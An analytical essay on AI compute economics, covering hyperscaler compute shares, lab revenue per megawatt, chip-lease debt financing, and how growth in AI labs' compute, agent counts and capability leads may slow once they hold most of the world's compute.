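Whether the labs can get that much depends mostly on the five hyperscalers, which owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they own the same share of what the world adds in 2028, and China gets another 10 percent, 19 percent remains. Even if the labs rented all of that, they would need another 53 percent of the world's additions from the hyperscalers to reach a majority in watts, or three quarters of what the five companies add. That share would fall to 58 percent if chips improved by a factor of 1.4 each year.

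The hyperscalers' share of new compute may be lower by 2028, because SpaceX is building quickly and outside investors are buying TPUs for Anthropic. But the labs still can't get a majority of the world's usable compute without a large part of the hyperscalers' new chips.

Google and Meta have profitable uses for these chips. Epoch AI notes that Meta's models for choosing Instagram posts, which are the same kind of neural network as language models, are very effective at keeping people on the site. Patel said Meta gained far more from using AI models to improve its ad algorithms than Anthropic earned by selling it access. Neither Google nor Meta publishes what a megawatt of advertising compute earns, so it's hard to know what rent would persuade them to give one up. Both also have frontier labs, so renting chips to a competitor could cost them more in the long run than they earn in rent. Google's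 lease from SpaceX suggests Google is short of compute itself.

The owners also have reasons to sell. Renting out compute is a large business for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a cloud company that turned away its biggest customers would lose them to a competitor. As Forlini points out, all three have invested in Anthropic and use its models, so they benefit when it grows.

SpaceX is training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while renting some of its compute to others, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). Patel expects Meta to weigh using its chips against renting them out in the same way. If he's right, these companies will rent out their chips when their own models do badly and keep them when their models do well. The labs' share of compute would then depend as much on how well their rivals' models do as on the labs' own revenue.

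### Free models, withheld models and flat revenue

Other companies can earn money from the same chips with open-weight models, whose parameters are free to use. Patel said selling access to one of them, Kimi, already earns more than the cost of the compute. He thinks this is one reason compute prices have begun to rise. If a small cloud company can make $20 million from a megawatt of compute with Kimi, it won't rent that megawatt to Anthropic for $15 million.

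Open-weight models also limit what the labs can charge their customers. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn reports, and at the end of June customers had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic offers discounts to customers who sign multiyear contracts, and it warns in its prospectus that it may have to lower prices.

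The labs can outbid sellers of open-weight models for compute while their own models are clearly better. Companies selling the same open-weight model compete mainly on price and speed, so their profits should stay low. A lab with a better model can charge more for each token, so it can pay more for a megawatt, even if the open-weight model runs just as fast on the same power.

But a lab has this advantage only if it can sell its best model. In August, Patel complained that OpenAI wasn't releasing a model called Astra and had stopped training for two weeks, and that Anthropic was holding back what people believed to be the next version of Mythos. He argued that such safety rules slow OpenAI and Anthropic more than they slow Chinese developers of open-weight models, so the gap between what customers can get from each narrows.

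Even a moderate loss of revenue could leave a lab unable to compete for compute. If competition reduces a lab's revenue from $50 million to $30 million per megawatt of inference capacity, and 40 percent of its compute is used for inference, its revenue across all its compute falls from $20 million to $12 million per megawatt. The lab can then no longer cover rent of $15 million per megawatt, let alone outbid anyone at $25 million.

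Some of these delays have been short. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 17 November test of a model called GPT-6.2 Astra, less than three months after the interview. A lab can also use an unreleased model in its own research, and Patel thinks labs might keep their best models to themselves for six months to stay ahead of competitors. That would make research compute more valuable to them but bring in no money from customers, so they would need investors or lenders to pay for their bids.

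OpenAI's recent revenue is a more immediate problem for the argument. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If its capacity grew steadily from 1.9 GW at the start of the year towards 5.5 GW at the end, it had about 5 GW by late November. It would then have been earning about $10 million a year per megawatt of all its compute, less than half of Anthropic's figure and no more than the usual price of compute.

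Over those two months OpenAI's capacity would have grown by 19 percent, so its revenue per megawatt would have fallen by 16 percent. Two months are too short to establish a trend, and OpenAI may have used most of the new chips for research. But Patel's forecast depends on both labs continuing to outbid other companies, and only Anthropic's revenue currently supports that. OpenAI can still bid high if investors expect its models to earn much more later.

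### Borrowing against a lease

Even a lab that can afford the yearly rent on a gigawatt usually can't afford to buy the chips, which cost tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic got more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs in 2026 by having investors buy them for it. Epoch AI traced how the $34.5 billion of borrowing works:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPUs for five years.
2. A company called AI XPV Platform, which exists only for this deal, borrows the money, buys the racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic.
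3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the racks to be sold. If a sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom makes up the shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

This arrangement separates the lease, the chips and the debt from the rest of Anthropic's business, so lenders know what they have a claim on. Broadcom takes the risk because it sells the chips. It doesn't have to provide any of the $30 billion unless something goes wrong.

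The debt has three parts. Banks bought the safest part, $6 billion that pays 1 percentage point more than US government bonds, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*. Insurers and other large investors bought $24 billion at 5.75 percent. Broadcom guarantees both of these parts, but not the remaining $4.5 billion, which pays 8.5 percent. An investment firm belonging to Apollo also put in $800 million and became the borrowing company's owner.

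Broadcom's guarantee is worth less than the gap between 5.75 and 8.5 percent suggests, because holders of the 5.75 percent debt are also repaid first. On $24 billion, that gap of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year.

Interest makes less difference to the cost of compute than these rates suggest. If Anthropic repaid all $34.5 billion in equal payments over five years, it would pay about $8.2 billion a year at 6 percent interest, $8.8 billion at 8.5 percent and $9.1 billion at 10 percent. Raising the interest rate from 6 to 10 percent would therefore add at most 11 percent to the cost of each megawatt of chips, which a lab with high revenue per megawatt can afford. The guarantee matters more because it attracts cautious lenders, such as insurers, who might not lend to a young company at any interest rate.

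Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing is unlikely to be what limits frontier labs' compute in the near term. Investors had lent almost $50 billion, including data center loans, for a program Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. They had also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. Because Anthropic's revenue has grown so much, Epoch AI expects it to be able to finance much larger projects.

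The next deal supports that view but came at a higher price. In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged $63 billion for more of Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Shortly beforehand, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) put the package at about $60 billion for 1.5 GW, or $40 billion per gigawatt, compared with less than $35 billion in the first deal. Anthropic was offering Blackstone a total return of more than 10 percent, though Blackstone may be taking more risk than the lenders in the first deal.

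Broadcom may reach the limit of what it can guarantee before lenders reach the limit of what they will lend. At the first deal's price, the 20 GW that Broadcom and its partners want to finance by 2028 would cost up to $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion as in that deal, it would be liable for about $600 billion. Its exposure shrinks as the labs pay, but most payments would come after 2028. Broadcom's losses would also come all at once. If AI revenue fell sharply enough for Anthropic to stop paying, other companies would be giving up chips too, and the racks would sell for little.

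Builders without a strong guarantor are more exposed. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub, and the owners of that capacity borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. The loans for the Lake Mariner data center carried 7.75 percent interest even with Google's support, probably because lenders worry about construction delays. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that if financing becomes unavailable or more expensive, its suppliers may deliver capacity late, charge more for it or fail to deliver it.

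Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. The $63 billion deal that month suggests he was exaggerating, at least for projects with a guarantor like Broadcom. He also has an interest in the matter, because if smaller developers can't borrow, the labs will have to rent more, at higher prices, from companies that build with their own money, such as his company SpaceX.

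## What happens to growth once the labs hold most compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have outgrown the rest of the industry by taking a larger share of the world's compute. They can do this only while other companies still have a share to lose. However many years it takes, a lab with 10 percent of the world's compute can outgrow the world's total by a factor of ten at most, and a lab with half can outgrow it by a factor of two at most.

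### Two sources of growth

A lab's compute is the world's compute multiplied by the lab's share, so its growth also has two factors:

growth of the lab's compute = growth of the world's compute × growth of the lab's share

In Epoch AI's illustration, the formula is 4 = 3 × 1.33. The table applies it to the worked example based on Patel's figures, with chips improving by a factor of 1.4 each year. It assumes the two labs take 60 percent of additions from 2028 on, and the world adds 95 GW in 2029 and 100 GW in 2030.

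| Year | Growth of world compute | Growth of labs' share | Growth of labs' compute | Labs' share at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 4.8 | 25.6% |
| 2027 | 2.58 | 1.46 | 3.8 | 37.5% |
| 2028 | 2.20 | 1.33 | 2.9 | 49.8% |
| 2029 | 2.04 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 55.0% |
| 2030 | 1.75 | 1.04 | 1.8 | 57.1% |

By 2030 the labs have 57 percent of all compute, so taking 60 percent of the new compute barely raises their share. The second factor is then close to 1, and the labs' compute grows at nearly the same rate as the world's. They could delay this briefly by taking a larger share of the new compute. But even if they took every chip added in 2029, their compute would grow only 3.1-fold that year.

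The limit applies to the two labs together. If each had a quarter of the world's compute, one of them could still double its share by taking the other's.

Epoch AI points out that while there is compute left to take, the labs can grow quickly even if chip production doesn't accelerate. Once they hold most of it, their growth depends on how fast the whole industry can build more.

### The cost of quadrupling every year

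Epoch AI estimates that if growth in the labs' compute converged with growth in the world's, keeping it at fourfold a year would require capital spending on AI to more than double annually from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers such spending growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

One way to test the estimate is to work out how fast spending would have to grow. If the world's compute quadruples every year, the amount added each year has to quadruple too. New compute is spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so spending has to grow by a factor of 4 divided by the yearly growth factor of compute per dollar. In May, Epoch AI used growth of about 30 percent a year in compute per dollar. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a newer figure of 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation.

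| Yearly change in spending | Growth in new compute, chips 30% better per dollar | Growth in new compute, chips 49% better per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Up 70% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Doubling | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Tripling | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Doubling spending each year would therefore fall well short. Spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year with the faster improvement and 3.1-fold with the slower one. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion to $29 trillion in 2030, or roughly a sixth to a quarter of today's world economic output. Not all of this money buys chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the hyperscalers' spending goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

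If two labs hold a constant half of the world's compute, they could quadruple their compute in 2029 only if the world added about 275 GW that year, almost three times what Patel expects. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, calculated that adding even 100 GW a year would cost about $5 trillion at current prices. Buildings and power plants for later years would bring the total to between $7 trillion and $10 trillion. In the first table, adding 100 GW in 2030 increases the labs' compute only 1.8-fold.

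Compute would keep growing, but very probably no longer fourfold a year. If spending keeps rising by 70 percent a year, as it has at the hyperscalers, new compute grows 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year. Even if spending stopped rising, the world's compute would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. These figures assume that total compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, that chips improved by 49 percent a year and that nobody scrapped any chips. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall".

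Individual training runs could also keep growing for a while after growth in a lab's total compute slows. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. By Patel's breakdown, a lab uses only 10 percent of its compute to develop its actual models. Raising that to 50 percent would allow one more year of fivefold growth but leave less compute for research experiments and customers. After that, the same limit would apply within the lab, and its training runs could not keep growing much faster than its total compute.

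### How much AI progress would slow

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI agents. It uses the "time horizon", a measure from the research group METR of how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an agent completes half of the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

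In one model, time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve only as fast as labs can run experiments. Time horizon then grows at a rate proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of time horizon. If a lab's compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, compute would double 1.3 times a year instead of twice, and the time horizon would double about every 11 months instead of every 7.

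When the model uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, agents that complete month-long tasks half of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The dates are illustrative, and the model's experimental support comes from only two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The model also assumes that AI researchers can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. If they could, the delays would be shorter or disappear.

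### Counting AI workers

Dwarkesh Patel bases his estimate of tenfold yearly growth in AI workers on dividing the available compute by the compute needed to run one worker. *Counting AGIs* uses the same formula. Patel has compute growing 4- to 5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, which together give 12- to 15-fold growth, and he rounded this down to tenfold. At that rate, OpenAI would go from about 10 million AI workers in 2026 to 100 million in 2027 and a billion in 2028, and by the end of the decade a single lab could have more AI workers than there are people on Earth.

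The starting figure is plausible. Li and Bye estimate that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run enough of today's best agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, partly because agents don't sleep. In the worked example, the world has roughly 100 GW of compute at the end of 2027. If those chips account for about that much, OpenAI's 5.5 GW at the end of 2026 could match the working hours of 8 million to 39 million employees if all of it ran agents.

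The growth rate is more doubtful. The next table compares a constant tenfold rate with two cases in which OpenAI's compute grows only as fast as the two labs' compute in the first table. In one, efficiency gains still triple the number of workers each year. In the other, OpenAI uses all of the efficiency gains to run larger, better models.

| End of year | Tenfold every year | Slower compute, same ability | Slower compute, better models |
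|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 113 million | 38 million |
| 2028 | 1 billion | 990 million | 110 million |
| 2029 | 10 billion | 6.7 billion | 250 million |
| 2030 | 100 billion | 37 billion | 450 million |

The number of AI workers changes surprisingly little when labs can no longer grow by increasing their share of compute. In the middle column, OpenAI still has more AI workers than there are people on Earth by early 2030. How OpenAI uses its efficiency gains matters far more, changing the 2030 figure 81-fold. Labs have usually wanted better models, so the real number is probably well below the one in the middle column, though each worker would also be more capable. Dwarkesh Patel acknowledged that the gains could go into making the workers more intelligent instead of adding more of them.

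The threefold efficiency gain is uncertain. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that shared advances in algorithms cut the compute needed for a given test score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but they come from directly comparing individual models, a method the paper describes as quite unreliable.

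These figures are for training a model, but the number of workers depends on the cost of running one. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the price of a token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That is also more than threefold a year, but part of the drop came from cheaper hardware, which the growth in compute already includes.

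Efficiency gains might also slow if compute growth slows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) traced most past gains to two changes that help larger models more: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, these changes account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, though they extrapolated this from experiments on very small models. If efficiency improved only twofold a year, the middle column would end at 7 billion in 2030 instead of 37 billion.

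Devoting a fixed share of compute to research would only briefly delay growth in the number of AI workers. If a lab spent half its compute on experiments that run no agents, it would have half as many workers, but tenfold annual growth would make up that loss in under four months. Research would keep the number down only if its share of compute rose steadily, which Patel expects.

An agent isn't yet equivalent to an employee. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the best from both labs, on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its staff. There may also not be enough paying work for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that using only a fifth of the compute to serve customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end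 of 2027.

The labs could also hold most of the world's compute without running most of its AI agents. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion employees if they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, which is 11 to 57 times as many as with the best models. If OpenAI and Anthropic ran only their best models on half of the world's compute, and everyone else ran models as cheap as DeepSeek's on the other half, everyone else would have over 90 percent of the agents. The two labs would then do most of the work only if each of their agents got at least 11 times as much done as each of the others. But the labs could run cheap models too, so with a majority of compute they could do most AI work of any given quality.

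### Compute share and capability

That capacity wouldn't give them a monopoly on capable models. Patel puts some Chinese labs at 100 to 200 MW of capacity. Anthropic will have at least 25 times as much by the end of 2026, but he said this difference "doesn't matter that much" for now.

Benchmarks mostly support him, though the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. It puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The public tests probably make open models look somewhat better than they are.

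Mertens and colleagues' findings conflict with Patel's view less than they appear to. Across 809 models released up to March 2025, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute, and they conclude that developers without enough of it are likely to fall behind. But they measured the compute used to train each model, which is a small part of a large lab's total. Below the frontier, they found that the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. Developers behind the frontier benefit from such gains and can also learn from a stronger model's output.

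Patel's figures for Anthropic's Mythos model show that a small lab can keep up for now but may not be able to for long. The model's main initial training run used under 200 MW for about two months, or at most about 400 megawatt-months. A lab with 150 MW could do the same run in under three months if it stopped everything else. If frontier runs grow fivefold in a year, the next one would take that lab more than 13 months on the same chips. To stay only a few months behind, the lab would need more compute or much better algorithms.

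*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argued that the gap will eventually close anyway, because each further increase in compute improves a model less. A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), showed that this depends on how one measures ability. Scores with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test, always converge in the long run, but measures without one, such as the length of task a model can complete, often don't.

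Two models can differ little on single questions and still differ a lot on long tasks. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a lab that trains with 25 times as much compute as its rival makes 39 percent fewer errors. If the rival gets 10 percent of questions wrong, the lab gets 6.1 percent wrong, a lead of 3.9 points. If the rival gets 1 percent wrong, the lead is only 0.4 points. But on a 100-step task where any error ruins the result, a rival with a 1 percent error rate per step succeeds 37 percent of the time, while the lab, at 0.61 percent, succeeds 54 percent of the time. A user would therefore notice the difference when leaving an agent alone for a week, but hardly at all when checking its work every hour.

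Once the labs stop gaining share of the world's compute, the ratio of their compute to everyone else's levels off. If training compute follows the same pattern, their lead on fixed tests will keep shrinking, but they will stay ahead on long tasks by a roughly constant factor. A single large rival could still do better than the average. Google DeepMind, for example, already had about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025.

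Other advantages of size could widen the labs' lead even if their share of compute stays constant. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that a lab can spread the cost of teaching a model a new skill over billions of conversations, so the lab with the most users can afford to teach the most skills. If models learn from their everyday work, the most widely used one will also learn the fastest. Small developers must fund each new model from far fewer sales. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation work, but that their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability.
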